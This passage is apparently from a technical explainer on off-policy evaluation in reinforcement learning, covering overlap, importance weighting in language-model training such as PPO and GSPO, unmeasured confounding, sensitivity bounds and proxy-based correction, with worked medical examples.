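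The actions must also overlap, meaning that in each state the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action the new policy might take. Small gaps add up over time. If on 1% of days the new policy uses a treatment that never appears in the log, 18% of patients will receive it at least once in 20 days. The other 82% of histories can still occur under both policies, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a gap of this kind makes the two distributions of histories mutually singular, with no histories in common. The density ratio for the full target doesn't exist, but the log still provides information about part of the target.

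Van der Laan and Kallus use this remaining part to construct a lower bound on the new policy's value. They count only the rewards that the policy would collect before reaching a state and action that the log doesn't cover. If rewards can't be negative, their total can't exceed the policy's true value, apart from estimation error.

State-action weighting also needs a complete state, meaning that the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) adds a causal version of this condition, in which the logged rewards and transitions for a given state and action must match those that would follow from deliberately assigning that action in that state. The per-decision estimator doesn't need a complete state, provided the log contains everything the behaviour policy used. In the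 coin-toss example, it would be unbiased even if nobody recorded how ill the patients were, because illness didn't affect the toss.

### Why estimate a known behaviour policy?

Estimating the doctors' probability of choosing each dose from the log can give a more accurate answer than using the true probability, even though we know it is 50% because they chose by coin toss. Suppose 60 of 100 patients happen to get the high dose and everyone's reward is 1. With the known ratios, the estimate is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12. With the observed shares as the behaviour policy, the ratios become 0.8/0.6 and 0.2/0.4, and the estimate is exactly 1, because the estimated ratios correct for the chance surplus of high doses.

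Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* why adding information that the behaviour policy ignored can help further. If severely ill patients happened to get more high doses, estimating the probability of each dose separately by severity corrects that imbalance too. In the one-step case with a limited number of states and actions, they show that weighting with these estimated probabilities is algebraically equivalent to a doubly robust estimator whose predictions are average observed rewards, so the analyst gets an outcome model without deliberately fitting one.

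When decisions span many steps, the analyst can estimate each action's probability from the preceding states and actions as well as the current state. Zhou and colleagues prove that using a longer history never increases the large-sample variance of the whole-trajectory and per-decision estimators. It doesn't change the large-sample variance of a doubly robust estimator with a correct outcome model, because that estimator has no avoidable variance.

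Estimating the probabilities from the history also introduces bias in small samples. Zhou and colleagues' bound on this bias grows with the length of the history and exponentially with the horizon, so known probabilities can be safer for long problems with little data. For state-action weighting, adding history raises the variance even in large samples, because the weights move back towards the product of ratios. Simulations of balancing a pole on a cart showed the same patterns. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the history length by weighing estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories. Their printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would reward long histories, so they presumably meant to add it.

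### When the population changes too

A hospital may want to evaluate the new policy on its own patients, using another hospital's log. For a single decision per patient, Uehara, Kato and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, multiply the density ratio of the patients' characteristics by the ratio of action probabilities. Their doubly robust estimator is

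$$E_P\!\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,\frac{\pi(A \mid X)}{b(A \mid X)}\,\big(Y - g(X,A)\big)\right] + E_Q\!\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,g(X,a)\right].$$

Knowing the behaviour policy no longer guarantees a consistent estimate, because the analyst still has to estimate the ratio q(X)/p(X). An ordinary doubly robust estimator that ignores the change of population loses its double robustness and relies on a correct outcome model.

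Uehara and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on classification datasets converted into decision problems. On the vehicle data, its mean squared error was between 0.019 and 0.037 across three behaviour policies, compared with 0.038 to 0.213 for an outcome model alone and 0.233 to 0.576 for weighting alone. The doubly robust estimator was more dependable overall, but weighting alone was more accurate on satellite images with all three behaviour policies. Another version of weighting, which estimated p and q separately and then divided them, had errors above 1 on both datasets.

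Choosing the best policy for a new population is sometimes easier than evaluating a given policy there. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift*, show that the best unrestricted policy treats exactly those people whose expected benefit, given their characteristics, is positive. Under covariate shift, people with the same characteristics have the same expected benefit in both populations, so the best policy is also the same. But the mix of patients matters when the policy must be simple. Suppose a drug helps severely ill patients by 2 points and harms others by 1, and a hospital must treat everyone or no one. Treating everyone gains 0.5 points on average if half the patients are severely ill, but loses 0.4 if only 20% are.

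The method of Uehara and colleagues needs a sample of the target's characteristics. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) notes that no such sample exists for a future period. If time is one of the inputs, future dates also have zero probability in the logged data, so the density ratio doesn't exist.

### Importance ratios in language-model training

When a language model generates a response, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action is a token (a word or part of a word). The policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token. Training typically involves generating a batch of responses, scoring them and updating the model several times on that batch. After the first update, the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the responses.

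The horizon can be thousands of tokens. If the squared ratios are independent across tokens and average just 1.005, a 1,000-token response has an average squared weight of about 147. State-action weights don't help, because the state is the entire history, and Kallus and Uehara show that $\mu_t$ is then the same as the product of ratios. Real outcome models are far from perfect, but a perfect one would remove all the variance from Jiang and Li's recursion except that from the choice of prompts, as long as the final score isn't random, because choosing a token completely determines the next state.

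Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and which Zhou and colleagues describe as widely used for fine-tuning language models, works with one token's ratio at a time. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big\{\,w_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\,\big\},$$

where $w_t$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the response was written. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better than expected the token turned out to be. With ε = 0.2, a good token with an original probability of 10% gives the model no further incentive to raise that probability above 12%. A bad one gives no further incentive to lower it below 8%. If a good token's probability has fallen below 8%, the incentive to raise it remains.

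This clipping is meant to limit how far the model moves based on old responses, rather than to stabilise an estimate, and the clipped objective no longer estimates the new model's average reward. The limit is relative, so it allows a probability of 50% to rise by 10 percentage points but a probability of 0.1% to rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

Even without clipping, a single token's ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, while the full importance weight also corrects for the probability of the preceding text. If all 1,000 tokens of a response have ratios of 1.01, every ratio is well within PPO's limits, but the whole response is about 21,000 times as likely under the current model as under the model that generated it. Token-level ratios have much lower variance than the full product, but they are biased, and the bias grows as the two models diverge.

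Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, uses the same ratio for every token in a response. This suits a reward that scores the response as a whole. The method raises the full product to the power of one over the number of tokens, which gives 1.01 in this example, and clips the result. This ratio also differs from the density ratio, because it is the flattening described earlier with an exponent of λ = 1/1,000. It barely reweights one response relative to another, so it is more useful as a measure of how far the model has moved.

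The ratio can also have the wrong denominator. Developers often generate text with software built for speed and train with different software. The two can give slightly different probabilities for the same model because they round numbers or order calculations differently. The denominator should come from the generating software, which is the true behaviour policy, but the training software may recalculate it. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when it was generated, the training software calculates 8% for the same model, and an update raises this to 8.8%. The training software then uses a ratio of 8.8/8 = 1.1 instead of the correct 8.8/10 = 0.88.

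Developers can correct this by recording the probabilities at generation and multiplying by the missing factor, here 8/10 = 0.8. Capping the factor prevents a few large discrepancies from dominating an update, but leaves some bias. The correction also can't restore overlap. If the generating software samples only from the most likely tokens, every other token has zero probability, and weighting can't recover how responses containing those tokens would have scored.

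## What do unmeasured variables do to estimates in reinforcement learning?

An unmeasured confounder is an omitted variable that affects both the behaviour policy's choices and the rewards. It can make the better of two treatments look worse.

### A single decision

Suppose half of the patients with an illness are severely ill. Doctors can see which ones and treat them more often, but nobody records severity.

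| Patient | Chance that doctors treat | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Treatment helps both groups. If the hospital treated everyone, 70% would recover, and if it treated no one, 55% would. But in the log, 58% of treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of untreated ones, so treatment appears harmful.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains this kind of bias as a change in the mix of hidden cases. For example, if half of all patients are severely ill but 80% of treated patients are, comparing treated with untreated patients in the log means comparing a mostly severe group with a mostly mild one.

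The action probabilities are wrong for individual patients. Doctors treated half of all patients, so an analyst evaluating a policy of treating everyone gives each treated patient a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The correct weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for severe patients and 1/0.2 = 5 for mild ones. The outcome model also wrongly predicts that 58% of all patients would recover if treated.

The doubly robust estimate is also 58%. The model's residuals average zero among treated patients, who all have the same weight, so the correction is zero. The bias formula accounts for the missing 12 points. Severe treated patients make up 40% of the log and contribute 0.4 × (−8) × (−0.75) = 2.4 points. Mild treated patients make up 10% and contribute 0.1 × 32 × 3 = 9.6 points.

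*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bounds, due to Manski and Robins, that can still rule out some answers from the log and need only a limit on the reward. Doctors treated half of the patients, and 58% of that half recovered, which is 29% of all patients. If the hospital had treated the other half too, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, treating no one would give between 35% and 85%. The effect of treatment could therefore be anything from −56 to +44 points. With two actions, this range is always as wide as the range of the reward, here 100 points, and always includes zero, so these bounds alone can never show which action is better.

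### A hidden variable over many days

Suppose treatment continues for several days, and the percentages in the table are the chances of a good day. The hidden variable could be drawn afresh each day, like how well the patient slept, or it could persist, like an underlying illness.

If the unmeasured variable is drawn anew each day, estimates from the log are wrong in the same way every day. Over 20 days, always treating would give 14 good days, but the estimate is 11.6. Never treating would give 11, but the estimate is 14.

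An omitted variable can also bias the estimated chance of moving from one state to another. Write $r$ and $p$ for the true average reward and transition probabilities of the action that the policy takes in state s. Tildes mark the versions estimated from the log. The error in the estimated value is then

$$\tilde V_t(s)-V_t(s) = (\tilde r - r) + \gamma\sum_{s'}(\tilde p-p)(s')\,\tilde V_{t+1}(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[\tilde V_{t+1}(s')-V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

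The first two terms are today's errors, and the third is the contribution of errors from later days. For example, suppose patients go home when they recover, and the analyst wants to estimate the expected number of days in hospital if everyone is treated. The true value satisfies V = 1 + 0.3V, so it is 1.43 days. The estimate from the log satisfies V = 1 + 0.42V, so it is 1.72 days. Of the 0.30-day error, 0.21 comes from the wrong recovery rate on the first day and 0.09 from later days.

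*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) shows that when U is drawn afresh at each step, averaging over it leaves an ordinary Markov decision process in the recorded states. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) shows that standard algorithms would work if the analyst knew the true transition probabilities between those states. The recorded state is therefore complete, but the transition probabilities estimated from the log are wrong.

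When an unmeasured variable U persists from day to day, the recorded state is incomplete because a patient's past also carries information about U. Among patients the doctors have treated every day, the odds of severe illness are 4 to 1 after one day, 16 to 1 after two and 64 to 1 after three. The table shows what an analyst would estimate from patients with matching treatment histories.

| Day | Good days if always treated | Good days if never treated |
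|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 77.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 79.2% |
| True value on every day | 70% | 55% |

The estimates approach 50% and 80%, because nearly everyone in the first group is severely ill and nearly everyone in the second is mildly ill. The apparent harm from treatment grows from 12 percentage points to almost 30.

Other estimators now give different answers. A model that ignores history predicts 58% good days under treatment on every day. Weighting with a treatment probability of 50% each day gives a patient treated on three days a weight of 8 and produces an impossible estimate of 105% for day 3. This disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a confounder is missing, because the 50% probabilities would also be wrong if doctors continued earlier treatments out of habit.

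Persistence in an unmeasured variable can sometimes help estimation. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) shows that different hidden processes can produce identical logs, so the right answer can't be determined from the logs in general. But it identifies a type of persistent variable, called a global confounder, for which consistent estimation is possible.

### Confounding at every step or at one

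Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, measure the strength of a confounder by Γ, the largest factor by which a change in U can multiply the odds of choosing one action over another. The doctors' odds of treating are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so Γ is 16.

Much weaker confounding can badly bias an estimate if it affects every decision. In an example by Namkoong and colleagues, a coin toss sets the unmeasured variable U to 0 or 1 at the start, the final reward equals U, and the actions have no effect. With Γ = 1.2, the behaviour policy takes action 1 about 52% of the time when U is 1 and 48% of the time when U is 0. After 20 steps, the estimated average reward from the logged data is 0.86 for always taking action 1 and 0.14 for never taking it, although both policies earn 0.5.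 If U influenced only one of the 20 choices, the estimates would be 0.52 and 0.48.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore develop bounds for cases where U affects one decision and the analyst knows which one. They give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An unrecorded condition such as undiagnosed heart failure may affect whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, but staff may then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

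A simple lower bound divides every positive reward by Γ. In the treatment example, with Γ = 16, it says only that at least 58/16 = 3.6% of patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone. A tighter bound uses the fact that the log already shows what happened to the treated half. Only the untreated half needs a worst-case prediction. The analyst gets this prediction f by fitting the treated patients' outcomes with an uneven squared error, which counts outcomes below the prediction Γ times as heavily as those above it. The best fit satisfies

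$$0.58\,(1-f) = 16 \times 0.42\,f,$$

so f is 7.9%, and the lower bound is 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 7.9% = 33%.

The bounds were tested in two medical simulators. The last two columns of the table show the largest Γ at which each bound still supported the conclusion.

| Simulation and conclusion | Actual Γ | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: giving antibiotics at the start is better than withholding them | 5 | 1.75 | 5.6 |
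| Autism: adding a speech device for slow responders is better than using one from the start | 1 | 1.32 | 2.78 |

In the autism simulation, children started with language therapy, and clinicians decided after 12 weeks whether to add the device. In one version, the researchers set Γ to 2 and made this adaptive approach worse than the alternative. Standard evaluation wrongly rated it as better, but the tighter bound showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage. When the researchers made the adaptive approach better, the bound supported it up to Γ = 4.2.

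Both simulators limit confounding to one decision by design, so these results do not show how often confounding is that limited in hospitals. The method also relies on importance weights for the other decisions, and Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond about 10 steps. Even two to five confounded decisions would require a different method, because the optimisation would no longer be convex and could have several local solutions.

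### Bounds for long-running decisions

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) bounds a policy's long-run average reward when U can affect every step. It uses the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far U can move the odds of an action from the average odds in the same recorded state. The paper calls this limit Γ, but this section uses Λ to avoid confusion with the previous measure. In the treatment example, the average odds are 1 to 1, so Λ = 4, whereas Γ = 16 for the same doctors.

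Their method weights each recorded state by how much more often it occurs under the new policy. In the long run, the weighted flow into every state must match that state's own weight:

$$E\!\left[\,w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s,u)}\;\Big|\; s'=k\right] = w(k) \quad \text{for every state } k.$$

The analyst doesn't know $b(a \mid s,u)$, the probability of each action given the state and U, but Λ limits its range. Each permitted set of probabilities implies a set of weights and hence a value for the policy. The smallest and largest of these values are the bounds, and Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are sharp under their assumptions.

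Limiting each step separately would make the bounds much looser. If each of 20 action ratios could be wrong by a factor of 1.2, their product could be wrong by a factor of 38. Kallus and Zhou call this approach "exponentially conservative", because its worst case assumes that U biases the estimate as much as possible at every step. They avoid it by restricting how U changes over time. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* also finds that its bounds are too conservative for practical use, even when confounding affects only one step, unless U is drawn independently at each step.

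Ignoring the known average of the weights also loosens the bounds, as in the hospital audit. With Λ = 4, the weight of a treated patient in the single-decision example lies between 1.25 and 5, and requiring the weights to average 2 limits recovery under universal treatment to 74%. Without that requirement, every treated patient could have a weight of 5, and the upper bound would be 145%.

Kallus and Zhou restrict U by requiring the new policy to change the frequency of each recorded state by the same factor for every value of U. This holds when U is drawn afresh at each step. It doesn't hold in general when U is fixed for each person, although they say it does. Suppose severity is permanent and the recorded state is whether the previous day was good or bad. Treating everyone would multiply the frequency of bad days by 50/54 = 0.93 for severe patients but by 10/18 = 0.56 for mild ones.

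The bounds are also hard to compute. The method handles only a limited number of distinct states, and an exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with that number. Kallus and Zhou therefore search for the extreme values by gradient descent. If the search stops before reaching them, the reported interval will be too narrow. They tested the method on small problems. In a two-state random walk, U changed the chance of an action from 25% to 75%, which corresponds to Λ = 3, and the bounds for that Λ contained the true value.

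### Variables missing only when the policy runs

Sometimes U is in the log but won't be available to the new policy. A hospital may have laboratory results for past patients but be unable to get them in time for new ones, or a lender may be barred from using a protected characteristic. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*.

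Analysts often drop such variables from the log, since the new policy can't use them. In the treatment example, dropping severity would bring back the wrong estimates of 58% and 70%. The correct weight uses different information in its two parts:

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid \text{variables available when the policy runs})}{b(a_t \mid \text{all logged variables})}.$$

When the denominator of the weights includes severity, the estimates are 70% and 55%. Kim and colleagues combine these weights with an outcome model that also uses the full log to build a doubly robust estimator. Unlike the bounds above, this estimator converges to a single correct answer, but only if the log contains every confounder and doctors sometimes choose each action for every kind of patient.

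Correcting this bias is separate from giving the policy more information. In the treatment example, the analyst needs data on severity to discover that treatment works, but the policy can work without it because treating everyone is best for both groups.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite in a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with 20,000 patients, five decision points and eight treatment options. They withheld a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers from the policy. Policies learned from a log without these variables were about as good as those learned with the corrected method. But giving the policy the disease subtype raised its value by 6.05 on the simulator's scale, with an interval from 5.58 to 6.53. Giving it any of the other five variables had no clear benefit.

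They also propose a test for deciding which variables to collect. Even when the subtype was free to collect, the procedure chose it in only 58.7% of runs and usually collected nothing in the rest, so it often missed a valuable variable. In simpler simulations with stronger confounding, the correction had a much larger effect. Policies learned without the withheld variables performed worse, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

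### Learning a policy for the worst case

When U is missing from the log, an analyst can choose the policy with the best worst-case value. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) do this for single decisions under the marginal sensitivity model. They derive a formula for the sharp worst-case value and estimate that value with a correction for errors in the fitted models. Their estimator has the lowest possible large-sample variance under standard conditions and avoids the unstable optimisation in an earlier method by Kallus and Zhou.

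The next table gives the improvement over random treatment in simulations where both robust methods used the correct Λ.

| Λ | Standard doubly robust learning | Kallus and Zhou's earlier method | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

At Λ = 2, the standard method did best, so protecting against confounding made results worse there. At Λ = 4 and above, the new method did best, although its advantage over random treatment also shrank.

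Hess and colleagues also used a randomised stroke trial that compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither. To create confounding, they removed 60% of untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure variable. Their method found the best policy at Λ = 24. But if the four treatment groups were originally equal in size, this procedure can't produce a Λ above about 3.1. The Λ that gives the best policy is therefore a poor guide to the actual strength of confounding.

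For many decisions, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) developed a method that needs no Λ, in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modify the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learns the Q-function. Their lower bound on the value of action a in state s is

$$\underline Q(s,a) = b(a \mid s)\Big\{\tilde r + \gamma\,\tilde E\big[\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')\big]\Big\} + \big(1-b(a \mid s)\big)\Big\{r_{\min} + \gamma\min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

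When the behaviour policy took action a, the formula uses the logged reward and next state. Otherwise it uses the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. This extends the Manski bound to many steps. In practice, the program searches a random sample of states for the worst next state, so it may miss the true worst case.

They tested the method on 12 Atari video games. An expert program saw the whole screen, while the learner saw the expert's actions but only part of the screen. In Pong, the learner couldn't see the opponent. The expert hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better to the learner than they were. A learner using the method learned to aim for the corners instead. The table shows average scores after a million training steps.

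| Game | Expert | DQN trained on the expert's games | DQN trained by playing | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| Breakout | 219 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Average of 12 games (random play = 0, expert = 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

The new method beat the expert in seven games. Li and colleagues suggest that the expert may have relied on irrelevant parts of the screen. The DQN that learned by playing usually began to improve after about three million steps, so its low score is partly due to the short training time.

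The comparison doesn't isolate confounding. A standard DQN can also fail because an expert rarely takes bad actions, so the values of those actions are poorly estimated. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) treats this lack of coverage as a separate problem, and notes that conservative Q-learning, which is designed to address it, doesn't remove confounding. Training a standard DQN on the expert's unmasked games would have helped separate the two causes.

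The lower bound also favours actions that the expert took often, because the formula uses worst-case values for the rest. Some of the success may come from copying a good player, and the main comparison doesn't include a program trained only to imitate the expert. Imitation alone would not easily explain the scores above the expert's, however. The theory also assumes that U is drawn afresh at each step, but an opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next.

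The methods make quite different assumptions, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Decisions | Assumption about U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namkoong and colleagues | Several | Affects one known decision, with limited strength | Bounds on a policy's value |
| Kallus and Zhou | Unlimited | Can affect every decision with limited strength, but state weights don't depend on it | Bounds on the long-run average |
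| Kim and colleagues | Several | Is in the log but unavailable to the policy | A consistent estimate and a learned policy |
| Hess and colleagues | One | Has limited strength | A policy for the worst case |
| Li and colleagues | Many | Is drawn afresh at each step, with no limit on its strength | A policy for the worst case |

### When caution picks the worse treatment

A worst-case policy can be poor even when all its assumptions are correct. In the original treatment example, the correct Λ of 4 gives a recovery rate between 36% and 74% if the hospital treats everyone, and between 44% and 81% if it treats no one. A hospital following the worst-case rule would treat no one, because the lower bound of 44% is higher than 36%. The Manski bounds, which Li and colleagues' formula reproduces for a single decision, lead to the same choice, with lower bounds of 35% for treating no one and 29% for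 treating everyone.

Under that policy 55% of patients would recover. This is above the guaranteed 44%, but below the 64% who recovered under the doctors' own decisions and the 70% who would recover if everyone got treatment.

The hospital could instead change its practice only if the new policy's lower bound exceeded the current recovery rate, which it can calculate directly from the log. Neither policy meets this standard, so the hospital would leave the decision to its doctors. It would avoid the harm of withholding treatment but miss the 6-point gain from treating everyone.

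Hess and colleagues offer a version of their method for improving on an existing policy. It computes the new policy's worst case and the old policy's best case separately, then compares them. The calculation can therefore count the same treatment as harmful under the new policy and beneficial under the old one, so the bound would allow for harm even if the two policies were identical.

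## Can the missing information be recovered?

Bounds and cautious policies account for an omitted variable without recovering it, but new data can sometimes supply the missing information. The analyst may be able to record the variable itself, find other measurements that partly reflect it, add more source populations, or obtain outcomes for a few target cases.

### Measuring more variables

If the auditors record severity at both hospitals, their estimate rises from 31.6% to the true 44%. They now assume covariate shift given both scanner type and severity. They still can't test this assumption without outcomes from Q, because another unrecorded variable could violate it in the same way.

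Recording severity also makes the weights more uneven. Because the short weights are averages of the long ones, the average squared long weight splits into two parts:

$$E_P[w^2] = E_P[w_s^2] + E_P\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(w \mid X)\big].$$

A variance can't be negative, so adding a variable never lowers the average squared weight. Adding severity raises it from 1.36 to 2.06, as calculated earlier. With 1,000 scans, the standard error becomes about 2.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the 12.4-point bias that adding severity removes.

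Overlap can become too hard to achieve when the analyst adjusts for many variables. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies strict overlap, which puts fixed upper and lower limits on the weights. The paper compares treated and untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to a source and a target. If every weight must lie between 0.1 and 10, and the analyst adjusts for 100 independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, the two populations' means can differ by at most 0.28 on average across the variables. With 10,000 variables, the limit is 0.028. Strict overlap therefore requires populations with many independent variables to be nearly identical on most of them.

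This limit is much looser if the variables are highly correlated. Extra variables also don't reduce overlap if the populations differ only through a short summary of them. Suppose hospitals P and Q differed only in scanner type and severity. Adding a hundred blood tests whose results had the same distribution at both hospitals, given scanner type and severity, would leave the true weights unchanged but make them harder to estimate.

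### When an extra variable makes the bias worse

Adding a variable can also increase the bias from one that is still missing, which statisticians call bias amplification. In a separate example, 400 patients choose between two hospitals. Half live near hospital Q, half are severely ill, and the two traits are unrelated. Each trait makes a patient more likely to choose Q.

| Patients (100 of each) | Choose P | Choose Q |
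|---|---|---|
| Far from Q, mild | 90 | 10 |
| Far from Q, severe | 60 | 40 |
| Near Q, mild | 40 | 60 |
| Near Q, severe | 10 | 90 |

Suppose the scan reader errs on 10% of mild patients and 40% of severe ones, wherever they live. The error rate at Q is 29.5%, and the unweighted rate at P is 20.5%. If the auditors know only where patients live and weight by that, their estimate for Q falls to 17.5%, and the bias grows from 9 points to 12. This happens because patients who live near Q but choose P are mostly mildly ill, and weighting counts each of them three times.

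*Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) proves that this happens in a wide class of models, including those where the two traits' effects on the choice add together, as they do here. It also constructs exceptions. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) likewise finds that adjusting for such a variable can reduce bias in some nonlinear models.

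Adjusting for a variable can increase the bias even when the variable affects the outcome. In a simulation in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for a confounder with a strong effect on treatment and a weak effect on the outcome raised the bias by about 65%. Analysts should therefore prioritize variables that affect the outcome.

The source data can mislead the auditors about which variables those are. In the example above, the error rate at P is 22% for patients far from Q and 16% for those near it. Distance predicts errors there only because it is related to severity among the patients who chose P. To recognize this, the auditors need to know something about how patients choose hospitals.

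### Two traces of the same hidden variable

Sometimes nobody can measure U, but the data contain proxies for it. In the earlier example, one proxy was the later move to intensive care, which happened to 80% of severely ill patients and 10% of the others. Adjusting for that proxy as an ordinary variable removed only about half of the remaining bias. A second proxy can remove the rest.

Call the move to intensive care $T_1$, and let $T_2$ be low blood oxygen on arrival, which occurs in 70% of severely ill patients and 20% of the others. The auditors need $T_1$ at both hospitals but $T_2$ only at P. They look for a bridge function h that satisfies

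$$E_P[Y \mid x, t_2] = \sum_{t_1} h(x,t_1)\,p(t_1 \mid x, t_2) \quad \text{for every } t_2.$$

For portable scans at P, the model errs on 48% of patients with low oxygen and 28% of the others. The shares who later moved to intensive care are 59% and 24%. Writing $h_1$ for patients who moved and $h_0$ for those who did not, the auditors solve

$$0.59\,h_1 + 0.41\,h_0 = 0.48, \qquad 0.24\,h_1 + 0.76\,h_0 = 0.28,$$

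which gives $h_1 = 5/7$ and $h_0 = 1/7$. At Q, 62.5% of patients with portable scans moved to intensive care. The estimated error rate for those scans is 0.625 × 5/7 + 0.375 × 1/7 = 50%, exactly right. The same calculation for standard scans gives the correct 20%, so the overall estimate is 44%.

To see why this works, suppose that once X and U are known, $T_2$ provides no further information about Y or $T_1$. Both sides of the bridge equation are then averages over u, and subtracting one from the other gives

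$$\sum_u p(u \mid x,t_2)\Big\{E[Y \mid x,u] - \sum_{t_1} h(x,t_1)\,p(t_1 \mid x,u)\Big\} = 0.$$

Under the completeness condition, the only function of u whose average is zero for every value of $t_2$ is the zero function. The expression in braces must therefore be zero for each u, as *Transporting Causal Mechanisms for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) shows in a similar derivation. If nothing in the braces changes between P and Q, the same h works for any mix of severe and mild patients. In the hospital example, completeness only requires that the rate of severe illness differ between patients with low oxygen and the rest. If severity had three levels, two oxygen categories would not be enough.

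Several assumptions replace covariate shift given X. The proxies must be related to each other and to the outcome only through U and X, each kind of patient must have the same chance of intensive care at both hospitals, and every kind of patient at Q must also occur at P. The auditors can check whether the two proxies are related in the source, but they can't directly test conditions that involve U. If hospital Q had more beds and moved 90% of its severely ill patients and 30% of the others to intensive care, the estimate for portable scans would be 57% instead of 50%.

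Weak proxies also make the estimate unstable. With 500 portable scans in the audit and plenty of data from Q, the standard error for portable scans is about 4 points. If low oxygen occurred in 50% of severely ill patients and 40% of other patients, the standard error would be about 16 points.

### Proxies for prediction

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for predicting outcomes for individual target cases as well as their average. It assumes that the mix of hidden subgroups U changes but the distribution of everything else within each subgroup stays the same. The method needs a proxy for U and a "concept", a variable through which the inputs X are related to the outcome within each subgroup. For example, a patient's region might be a proxy for income, and a doctor's summary might be the concept linking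 raw health records to a diagnosis. The analyst needs the proxy and the concept in the source data but only X in the target data.

The method first recovers the source distributions that involve U, up to the names of the subgroups. It then estimates how much more common each subgroup is in the target, using the technique that corrects label shift but with U in place of Y. The final prediction is

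$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_u p(y \mid x,u)\,p(u \mid x)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

In the earlier example where severe illness rose from 30% to 70% of patients, this formula gives the correct new error rate of 51% on portable scans. For a new target, the analyst only has to re-estimate the subgroup ratios. But the method for discrete data requires X and the proxy to each have at least as many categories as U, and the subgroups must differ enough in the recorded variables to tell them apart.

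*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) uses a bridge function instead of recovering U, so U can be continuous. But the analyst must also have the proxy and the concept for the unlabelled target cases used in adaptation. In a simulation, one subgroup made up 10% of the source and up to 90% of the target. The method's accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on target labels, while methods that assumed covariate or label shift became much less accurate.

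They also tested it on chest X-rays, predicting whether a radiologist had found anything abnormal. They resampled the source data so that 10% of women's scans and 90% of men's had no abnormal finding, and changed these shares in the target data. With age as the proxy and the radiologist's report as the concept, the method recovered much of the accuracy of a model trained on target labels. This test favors the method because the label also comes from the report. A hospital with reports for its target scans could extract most of the labels directly.

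### Proxies over time

Sequences of decisions often provide proxies without extra measurement. If a hidden state persists, past and current observations both carry information about it. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, use both as proxies to evaluate a policy from confounded logs.

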